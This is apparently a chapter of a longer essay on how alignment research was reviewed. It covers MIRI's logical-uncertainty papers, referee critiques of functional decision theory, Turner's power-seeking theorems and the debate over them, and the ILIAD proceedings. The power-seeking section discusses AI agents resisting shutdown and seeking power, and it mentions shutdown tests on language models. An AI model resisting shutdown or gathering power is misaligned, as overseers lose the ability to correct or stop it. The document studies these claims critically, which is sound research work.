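Some of the 2016 criticism applied regardless of where MIRI's research was heading. The gaps in the proof were problems whatever the theorem was for, and MIRI revised the paper because a reviewer found them. A specialist who knew nothing about AI risk could also say which earlier work was missing.

Predictions about follow-up were much less reliable. One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" didn't expect its methods and results to lead to significant future work. If Soares's account is right, the paper had helped produce logical induction by the time the reviews became public. The reviewer had little chance of knowing this, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, and the outside experts judged the two halves without seeing how MIRI had combined them.

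This doesn't mean that reviewers should give unfinished programs the benefit of the doubt. Many researchers believe that their minor papers will add up to something, and we are looking at a case where they did. But in its April announcement, MIRI had named a specific next result, a single method that would achieve what both papers did, and outsiders could check whether it arrived, which it did within five months. Open Philanthropy could have sent both papers to the same reviewers and asked whether a combined method would matter, or waited until September and sent them *Logical Induction*.

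## A journal referee on functional decision theory (2018)

Philosophers have worked for decades on decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given an agent's beliefs and goals. A reviewer can therefore compare a new proposal with a large literature, which the reviewers of MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty mostly couldn't do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a new theory of rational choice. At more than 30 pages, it is far longer than a workshop paper, but it is lightly formalized and has no theorem of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares also sent a paper on the theory to a philosophy journal, and one of the referees later published much of his report, which shows how a specialist judged whether the framework was new.

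### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and left B empty otherwise.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Taking only B is strong evidence that B is full, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action causes. The predictor has already left, so nothing the agent does can change the probability p that B is full. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more than taking only B, whatever p is.

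Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm", in the words of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out the agent's function too. If the function's output were "take both", she would probably have predicted that and left B empty, so FDT recommends taking only B.

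Write V for the payoff and a for an action. The three theories maximize different quantities:

- EDT: E[V | the agent does a]
- CDT: E[V | do(the agent does a)]
- FDT: E[V | do(the agent's function outputs a)]

Here "do" means changing one thing and recalculating only what depends on it.

FDT and EDT recommend different choices if box B is transparent too and the agent can see the million in it. In this version, the predictor fills B if she predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing it full.

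| Theory | Opaque B: take only B | Opaque B: take both | B visibly full: take only B | B visibly full: take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Only the FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind. When it works out what each choice is worth, it doesn't use the fact that it can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by arguing that agents who would take both boxes almost always find B empty.

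The equation matters, because changing what "do" applies to changes the agent's choice. But FDT also needs a graph of everything that would be different if the agent's decision function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares draw that graph by hand for each problem, and they say finding a general way to construct it is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

### The referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit their paper after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz found this understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, but he thought a few more rounds of revision could probably have made the paper publishable.

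He also thinks FDT is wrong, but he didn't count that against the paper, because published arguments rarely convince him either. He asked whether the paper made a significant point, was clearly written, placed itself correctly in the literature and supported its claims with coherent arguments, and he thought it did only the first.

One of Schwarz's complaints was that the paper conflated two questions an agent could ask: what would happen if it took only B, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking only B. If B is transparent and empty, the natural answer to the first is that the agent would get nothing. The answer to the second may be that it would get a million, because the predictor would have foreseen the choice. Schwarz advised using the second question throughout, because otherwise FDT would be a version of CDT combined with an implausible claim about what English sentences mean.

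The second question has its own problem, because what a particular function outputs is a mathematical fact. Supposing a different output is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so "if FDT recommended taking both, B would be empty" would be true, but so would "if FDT recommended taking both, B would contain a million." Schwarz also asked whether FDT's answers to other problems should stay fixed while the agent imagines a different answer to this one.

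Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This defense is fair for an agent that hasn't worked out its decision yet, but weaker for one that is already nearly certain what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the theory to both kinds of agent.

Schwarz wondered why the agent couldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes only B", which is at least possible. Kocurek later developed a similar answer in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function describes its decisions. People rarely are, but an AI system that can read its own source code might be. Kocurek argues that such agents can reinterpret the terms in the impossible statement without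 necessarily breaking the rules of probability. Which reinterpretations are reasonable is still an open question. Kocurek favors CDT, so this follow-up did not come from a supporter of functional decision theory.

### How much of the theory was new

Schwarz complained that the paper mentioned neither David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* nor Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, although FDT closely resembles both. The public version of the paper does cite a later work by Gauthier, along with Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham, but only in a one-sentence list of similar ideas. It doesn't cite Fisher, who had already repaired problems in Gauthier's version and defended the result against CDT in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*.

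In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz later grouped FDT with the theories of Fisher and Meacham. He traced these theories to the idea of binding, or committing your future self to a choice. Edward McClennen and others had argued that binding can protect some agents from a sure loss.

| Earlier author | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|
| Gauthier | Have the disposition that you expect to bring you the most, and act on it |
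| McClennen | Carry out your plan even when breaking it would now be better for you |
| Meacham | Do what you would earlier have bound yourself to do |
| Spohn | Turn yourself into an agent who takes only B, even if you may never face the problem |
| Fisher | Act on the disposition that was best to have before the problem began |

Like FDT, these views base a choice on more than the future effects of a single act. Meacham had also suggested that there is some reason to prefer a theory if people who use it generally end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on a similar argument. They acknowledge that others had long known that an agent could do better than both CDT and EDT, and describe their contribution as a single simple rule for doing so.

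FDT is new in having an agent reason as if it were choosing for everything that computes the same function, including people it could never have influenced. Schwarz's strangest counterexample depends on this. A woman is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, and she has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather be miserable than never have existed. Nothing about her could have affected her father, so a theory based only on the effects of her own dispositions would recommend against having the child. But if FDT recommended against having children, her father would probably not have had her, so FDT recommends having the child.

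FDT is therefore more than relabeling (giving new names to known ideas without adding a result, prediction or method). But its most distinctive advice is hard to check. Some defenders objected that the example gives the FDT agent a worse problem than the CDT agent, because the CDT agent's existence doesn't depend on what CDT recommends. Another argued that the father's choice can't have been the same as his daughter's, because his own existence wasn't at stake in the same way. Schwarz replied that the daughter only needs reason to believe that it was the same, and asked to see FDT properly applied to the case. Neither side can settle this by calculation without a general rule for drawing the graph.

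### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz's simplest objection concerns a blackmailer who can ruin you but will settle for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed.

In a comment on Schwarz's post, a defender of FDT objected that it does recommend paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Suppose ruin would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, plus a few people who wouldn't. Someone who would pay loses $1. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in a thousand, a refuser loses $100 on average, so FDT recommends paying. At one in a million, the average loss is 10 cents, so FDT recommends refusing. Schwarz accepted that the error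 rate matters, but his objection only needs a sufficiently reliable blackmailer.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave a higher-stakes example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. She is long dead, and you are the last person in the universe. FDT recommends the left box because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb there, so they save $100 at a tiny risk of death. MacAskill thinks that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one.

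Abram Demski, who had worked on logical uncertainty at MIRI, replied that taking the left box is the best policy under the probabilities that define the problem. Demski called FDT an umbrella term, partly vague by design, and preferred to defend updateless decision theory, which judges a policy by its expected value before the agent observes anything and is the subject of a 2025 paper by Demski. Another commenter noticed that MacAskill hadn't specified what the predictor's simulation of you sees, a gap that a formal statement of the problem would have exposed. If the simulation sees no bomb, then a real bomb means the predictor made a mistake, and updateless decision theory recommends the right box too.

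MacAskill's other objections depend less on intuition. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't computing anyone's decision function, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the case for taking one never seemed to depend on how she made her prediction. It is also unclear when two systems compute the same function. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It could be computing the negative of each answer, or the same answer in a country where the minus sign means "positive". Until Yudkowsky and Soares explain how to decide such cases, MacAskill considers FDT more of a "promissory note" than a theory.

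Schwarz also thinks that FDT is "not playing the same game" as its rivals, which evaluate acts, while FDT seems to evaluate ways of deciding. This explains much of the disagreement. Someone can consistently hold that it is good to be a person who refuses blackmailers and that paying is still the better act once threatened. Schwarz also suggests that a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, so blackmailers will avoid it. Defenders of FDT reply that this changes the agent's goals and leaves the original problem unsolved.

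Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents get more of what they want in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Schwarz answered with a variation on Newcomb's problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor fills box B only for people who would take both boxes in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, so people who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original. It is less fair by the definition above, because the payoff depends on behavior in a different problem, but that doesn't show that an agent should care only about fair problems. A commenter argued, plausibly, that trustworthy people are rewarded far more often than punished in real life, but this is a claim about the world rather than about rationality.

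### A related paper that a journal accepted

Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. According to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), philosophers had voted that journal the second best in their field. Soares and Levinstein (2017) had presented an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, three years before at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle.

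The paper did not solve the problem of impossible suppositions. According to the abstract of the journal manuscript, a full version of FDT will need a theory of them. The manuscript also covers Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier in a single sentence. So neither a solution to that problem nor a fuller account of FDT's predecessors can explain the different outcome.

However, the manuscript engages much more closely with current defenders of CDT, and its official definition of FDT refers to what the agent's algorithm outputs, as Schwarz had advised. It also uses examples where more readers are likely to share the intended intuition. In one, Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will wait for you there. Staying in Damascus or going to Aleppo is worth 1,000 if you escape and 0 if you die. Climbing Mount Olympus is worth −1 if you escape, but 500 if you die, because you get to talk to the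 gods. Wherever Death is waiting, both cities are worth more than Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death's predictions are never wrong, so you will get 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus, which is why FDT and EDT both recommend climbing.

Levinstein and Soares also use a case of Arif Ahmed's, which Schwarz describes in *Dicing with death*. You can pay a small fee to let a coin that Death can't predict choose your city. This cuts your chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2, yet CDT seems to recommend keeping the money. Schwarz denies that CDT, properly spelled out, gets such cases wrong.

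The claims also became slightly more modest. EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples" in the workshop version and the manuscript, but only "counterexamples" in the published abstract. These differences may have helped the second paper get published, but it also had a different coauthor and presumably different referees, and journals reject most submissions anyway.

### What a quick review would probably miss

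A workshop reviewer would probably have noticed the impossible suppositions, because Yudkowsky and Soares discuss them openly, but could much more easily have missed their claim about James Joyce's representation theorem. A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences follow certain rules acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT as well as CDT, which makes FDT seem to rest on established mathematics.

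Schwarz compared the claim with the conditions in Joyce's book and found two that FDT seems to break. First, probabilities must stay coherent when the agent supposes that it performs an action, and they may not if the supposition is impossible. Second, the agent must be certain, under that supposition, that it performs the action. But if FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, the threat will probably never come, so the agent will probably never refuse anyone. A reviewer with three papers to read in a few weeks would be unlikely to find these problems without already knowing Joyce's theorem. Noticing the missing reference to Fisher also took a specialist.

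A hurried reviewer might well have based a verdict on the $1 blackmailer, because anyone can have an opinion about that example. Schwarz conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares could prove their judgment from neutral premises. The argument has continued on LessWrong, where posts for and against FDT appeared as late as June and July 2026.

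## The power-seeking theorems (2021): a sound proof and a disputed conclusion

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro conjectured that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as computing power and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The agent in "Corrigibility" that blocks its shutdown button is an example. Skeptics replied that people were projecting human instincts onto machines, and in September 2019 several well-known researchers, including Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, debated it publicly without settling much. In a *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner wrote that they should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system would learn to seek it.

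Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, studied what optimal policies tend to do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) went through many versions before it appeared at the main NeurIPS conference, rather than a workshop, in 2021. It has full definitions and long proofs, so it is not a lightly formalized proposal. Its claims narrowed between versions. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner conceded that one early result was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. An early version also presented a theorem that farsighted agents usually acquire resources, but by 2021 that claim had become a conjecture. The remaining theorems seem to be correct. Most of the later dispute, including Turner's own change of mind, has been about what systems learn rather than what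 is optimal.

### A definition of power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making one choice after another. At each step the agent sees which of a finite set of states it is in and picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy picks an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future, since a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value.

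Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. They write the word in capitals to separate it from the everyday one:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

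Suppose an agent can either stop or continue. Stopping puts it in a state called Off, where it stays forever. Continuing takes it to a junction. From there it can move to X, Y or Z, where it also stays forever. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such reward. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

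If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it should head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be that state, so stopping is optimal with probability 1/4 and continuing with probability 3/4. With 99 end states beyond the junction, continuing would be optimal with probability 99%. These probabilities are the same whenever the rewards are drawn independently from a single continuous distribution, even if they aren't between 0 and 1.

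### The argument from swapping rewards

Independence is a strong assumption, and in 2021 Turner and colleagues found a way to avoid it. For example, a single reward function might make stopping optimal by assigning 10 to Off, 3 to X, 2 to Y and 1 to Z. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states, and continuing is optimal in 18 of them.

The general proof uses a swap instead of counting all the arrangements. If Off has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of Off and X gives X the highest, so every reward function that favors stopping becomes one that favors continuing. Two different reward functions never turn into the same one, so those that favor stopping can't outnumber those that favor continuing. Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. When they say that "most" reward functions favor one action over another, they mean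 that in every orbit, at least as many favor the first action as favor the second, so "most" may mean only half. The example gives three to one because Off can swap with any of three states, but they left open whether more possible swaps always make the tendency stronger.

The same argument works for larger environments if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, and the two sets don't overlap. The easiest case is shutdown, a single state with no way out. An agent that could end up in many other states will usually do better by avoiding it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

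The condition about overlap matters. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, because north keeps one more end state open. Yet for random rewards, north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. An agent that wants an end state available by both routes does better to go northeast, because north would be a detour. The theorem therefore isn't true by definition, since an agent can do worse by seeking POWER. The proofs identify situations where it usually won't.

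### What a claim about trained systems would need

Nothing so far involves training, a neural network or a person with an off switch. To conclude that the systems AI companies build will seek power over people, somebody has to add at least the following:

- Training makes a system nearly optimal, or the result also holds for systems that aren't.
- The trained system pursues a goal that a reward function can describe.
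- The goals that come out of training are about as varied as the rearrangements in an orbit, and not concentrated on those that favor stopping.
- The real world has the symmetries that the proofs require.
- Keeping options open means taking control away from people, to a dangerous degree.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) separate some of these steps. They first argue that highly capable systems will probably develop broad, misaligned goals. They then defend three more claims: that many goals give a reason to seek power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that the resulting systems could gain control of key levers of power. The theorems support only the claim that many goals give a reason to seek power.

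Turner and colleagues acknowledged several of the gaps. They warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents usually see only part of their environment, and they wrote that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. But in the same discussion they wrote that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". In the mathematics, such an agent only chooses a path that doesn't lead to Off, and nobody is trying to turn it off.

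The symmetry condition is also stricter than it looks. A LessWrong reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions pointed out that if one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random, no policy can guarantee a particular final position except by ending the game at once. The exact copy that the proof needs then doesn't exist, although staying alive still seems like a good strategy. Turner and colleagues had written that irregular randomness could make the condition hard to meet, and hoped that later work would allow for approximate symmetry.

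The assumption about varied goals is probably the weakest part of the argument. Suppose designers want an agent to stop when asked, and 95% of the time they write a reward function that makes stopping optimal. Continuing is then optimal only 5% of the time. Most rearrangements of those reward functions would make continuing optimal, but the designers aren't choosing among rearrangements. Another commenter imagined a game of up to a million steps in which each reward function rewards only quitting at one particular step. At step 436, nearly all of these reward functions favor playing on, but that wouldn't prevent anyone from training an agent to quit at that step.

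Turner and colleagues also saw this problem. They noted that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but said it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers' skill, and counting rearrangements provides no evidence for it.

### Turner's later view

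At first Turner drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In September 2021 he argued on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective was the wrong way to think about building aligned AI, and gave the paper as a reason. This was a careful use of the result, as a warning against one kind of design. He went further in the abstract of his doctoral thesis (Turner, 2022), where he wrote that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggested that an agent "would very probably resist correction".

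On 16 May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his LessWrong post explaining the paper. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He also wrote that it gave "a cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning", and that he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't absorbed his later post, "Reward is not the optimization target".

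His reason concerns the second assumption in the list, that a reward function is the agent's goal. In training, reward is a signal that adjusts a neural network. In a note on his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner writes that reward is in many cases like a learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the network. A system trained with a reward for winning games needn't want reward, just as people shaped by evolution to have children may want something else. If so, counting reward functions doesn't tell us how many possible systems would want to avoid shutdown.

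In 2024 he was blunter, writing in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems." He blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. But he didn't retract the mathematics. The harshest criticism from 2023 is of the post rather than the paper, and he has said elsewhere that he is still proud of the paper and thinks it was well written within its scope. He also added disclaimers about reward to a later version.

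### Retargetable decision-makers and trained agents

Turner made his first repair before he changed his mind. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They showed that the swapping argument needs only a "retargetable" decision-maker, meaning one that a change in some setting can redirect from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one.

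One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 for any other number changes the choice from A to B, so most numbers lead to B. A rule that always picks A isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The condition is broad enough to cover agents that settle for any good enough option, and even agents that try to do as badly as possible. It also covers Jessica Taylor's quantilizers if every plan is equally likely in their base distribution, although most of their safety comes from using ordinary human actions as the base.

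This result no longer assumes that the agent is optimal or can see its whole environment, but it still depends on how goals are distributed. The rule with six numbers has a "tendency" toward B only if nobody deliberately chooses the number, since someone who wants A can enter 1.

Krakovna and Kramar tried to extend the argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, then faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Suppose neither shutdown nor a second state, which the agent can now visit repeatedly, came up in training. Swapping the rewards of these two states doesn't affect the rewards the agent received in training, so both versions of the goal are consistent with them. The agent can receive the shutdown reward only once but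 the other reward many times, so if it cares enough about the future, the swap turns an agent that would shut down into one that wouldn't.

This is an improvement because it counts only the goals that training leaves open. It still assumes that the agent has a goal of this kind, and that goals which fit the training data equally well are about equally likely. It also depends on the training data. If developers had trained the agent on many shutdowns, the swap would change rewards the agent had already received, and the proof would no longer apply as it stands.

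Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, start from the reward functions that people write, which often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. For example, a company might reward an AI system for holding cash, which the company values only for what it can buy. The system would then have a reason to hoard cash. If this kind of mistake is common, real reward functions could favor power more than random ones do. This seems a more promising way to argue for the conclusion than counting rearrangements, because researchers could check how often people make the mistake.

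Recent shutdown tests on language models (see "Corrigibility") provide only indirect evidence. They neither confirm nor refute the theorems, which don't predict how often a given trained model will resist shutdown. A more direct test would train many agents with the same rewards, varying only the random starting point, and then put them in a new situation where they could shut down for the first time. If most chose to shut down, goals that fit the training data equally well would evidently not be equally likely to be learned.

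### What the philosophers dispute

Philosophers have mostly accepted the theorems and questioned the inferences drawn from them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than that power is useful. It must show that many kinds of intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals too.

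Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues at best support a different premise, that an agent already trying to take over would resist shutdown. This premise would answer people who say we could simply turn such an agent off, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to attempt a takeover. An agent could seek POWER to save the whales, for example. Thorstad seems clearly right on this point, since Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they wrote that they didn't yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

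His most inventive objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose that Off becomes ten separate dream states with independent rewards. There are then 13 end states, and the probability that stopping is optimal rises from 1/4 to 10/13, or about 77%. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would now choose Dreamland. Either developers can fix the problem by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict its behavior.

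A defender can take the second option and still keep part of the argument. If an agent gives all ten dream states the same reward, the probability that shutdown is optimal goes back to 1/4. A switched-off computer plausibly offers very little variety that anyone could care about, while the world outside offers a great deal. However, this reply relies on a view about which differences agents are likely to care about. X, Y and Z might also differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, in which case the probability that continuing is optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

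Thorstad also asks why we should learn anything about an actual agent by rearranging its values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make this person more dangerous. The analogy works well against an argument that simply counts reward functions, but less well against Krakovna and Kramar, who ask which goals remain possible after training. We know a good deal about how people acquire a conscience, but much less about what a new kind of AI system will want in an unfamiliar situation.

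The disagreement is therefore about how much training narrows the possible goals. Thorstad thinks it narrows them a lot, because language models understand human morality well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, an example from Stuart Russell, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer when asked, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do while working on its own.

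Gallow and Tarsney also used formal methods. In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), Gallow asked what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do because of rationality alone. He found a bias toward leaving less to chance and another toward preserving their desires. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second bias in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), arguing that an agent can abandon a goal without having failed to pursue it. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found some tendency to keep options open, but argued that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

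Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but it often predicts little. In many situations, no useful definition of power ranks the agent's options. One option might bring more money and another more political influence, and which is worth more depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney expects the claim to predict more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because that would serve almost any goal. If so, the theorems may be least informative about the systems that researchers can safely test.

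### Is it mathiness?

The argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* depends on its mathematics. Without the condition about overlapping outcomes, the conclusion fails, as the example with the detour shows. The mathematics also let readers find the exact assumptions they wanted to reject, which was much harder with Omohundro's prose argument. Turner and Tadepalli then removed one of those assumptions, and Krakovna and Kramar replaced another.

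The wording is more open to criticism. POWER measures how well an agent could do on average across many goals, but most people who hear that an AI system seeks power think of power over other people. This is close to what Lipton and Steinhardt call a suggestive definition. The capitals help distinguish the two meanings in the text, but the title doesn't mention that the result is about a count of reward functions.

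Other people then used the theorem for more than it proves. The introduction to an episode of the TDS podcast, *Will powerful AIs tend to seek power?*, called the paper "the spotlighted NeurIPS paper on power-seeking" and said that we should apparently expect highly capable systems to seek power by default. A researcher told Turner that they often sent colleagues at DeepMind to the paper, because a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's. People extended the conference's approval of the theorem to the argument for AI risk. Mathiness affects readers in roughly this way, even when the author has proved everything and stated the caveats.

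The LessWrong reader who had spent 40 hours on the paper warned about this in 2021, before it appeared at NeurIPS, and advised people not to cite the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument. Turner agreed, but replied that the paper now had enough caveats to make the advice unnecessary. About two years later, he added a much stronger warning to his own post.

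## The ILIAD proceedings and the Alignment Journal (2024 to 2026)

NeurIPS had vouched for the theorems in the power-seeking paper, but some of the most useful criticism, including the LessWrong reader's warning, was in an online discussion that conference readers had no particular reason to visit. Since 2024, the organizers of ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, have been trying to offer careful review and frank criticism in one place. They began with proceedings for the conference's own papers. Some of them then started the Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026.

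An EA Forum entry quotes the founders of the Alignment Forum explaining in 2018 that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but that an online forum could now review work faster and more thoroughly.

### What academics and forum researchers hold against each other

In 2025 the ILIAD organizers described in *Proceedings of ILIAD* the complaints they had heard from academics and alignment researchers about each other. Some academics consider alignment research sloppy. They think alignment researchers reinvent known ideas, neglect earlier literature, avoid their strongest critics and overrate themselves. Some alignment researchers find academics unacceptably slow and too fond of credentials and small, safe problems. They also think academics won't criticize misleading work in public or give up on approaches that have failed. The organizers saw substantial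 truth in many of these complaints but thought they were often aimed at the wrong targets.

Both sides can use functional decision theory as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't cite Justin Fisher's similar theory, but the related paper that a journal did accept was published three years after its workshop version.

According to the organizers, a good journal ensures that someone carefully reads a paper that everyone might otherwise skim or ignore. It also picks reviewers who know the subject and makes authors compare their work with earlier work. A good forum gets comments within hours from the most interested readers, and many readers together may find a problem that two reviewers would miss. The organizers wanted all of these benefits, and they treated researchers' time as the scarcest resource.

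### The first issue

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference, held at Lighthaven in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organizers took more than eight months to publish nine of its workshop papers. They called the delay "silly" and said publication should take two months at most. Several people had warned them that proceedings are an enormous amount of work, and the work became a burden because it was nobody's main job.

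Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organizers assigned at random. This gave every paper two reviews without recruiting reviewers, but people often had to judge work outside their expertise. If three of 25 possible reviewers know the literature a paper belongs to, two reviewers picked at random will include at least one of those three only 23% of the time. This is a serious weakness for conceptual papers, because a reviewer who doesn't know the literature can check the algebra but probably can't tell whether the idea is new.

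More established venues have a milder form of the same problem. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) dropped its single yearly deadline partly because assigning all reviewers at once meant matching them to papers by availability, not necessarily by expertise.

The organizers also admitted that they had lacked experience and had found it hard to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good. They reported about 25 submissions, without saying which issue they meant. If they meant the first, they published a little over a third of what they received.

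### Paying reviewers at ODYSSEY

The second conference, ILIAD 2: ODYSSEY, took place at Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August 2025. For its proceedings, the organizers recruited reviewers instead of assigning them at random. They also planned to post submissions publicly during review so that anyone could send the editor a report. Reviewers would start anonymous and write their first reports separately. They would then read one another's reports and the author's answers, and discuss the paper in private.

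Reviewers earned $200 for a useful review and $400 for one the editor judged excellent, whether it was favorable or not. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a public summary, called a reviewer abstract. In plans published in April 2026, the Alignment Journal put the total at about $850 per paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus the $100. An average of $300 would mean that about half the reviews were rated excellent.

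The organizers defined the scope loosely. When a reader asked about several unusual topics, they replied that they would consider a paper if its subject was worth studying and no other venue could review it substantially better. They preferred an imperfect review to none. They also welcomed the same reader's proposal for a taxonomy of the many definitions of "agent". They judged a paper by whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than what already existed, not by whether it was novel enough to "deserve" publication. This suits a field where several people may have given the same idea different names, because a paper that sorts out the names can be useful without a new result.

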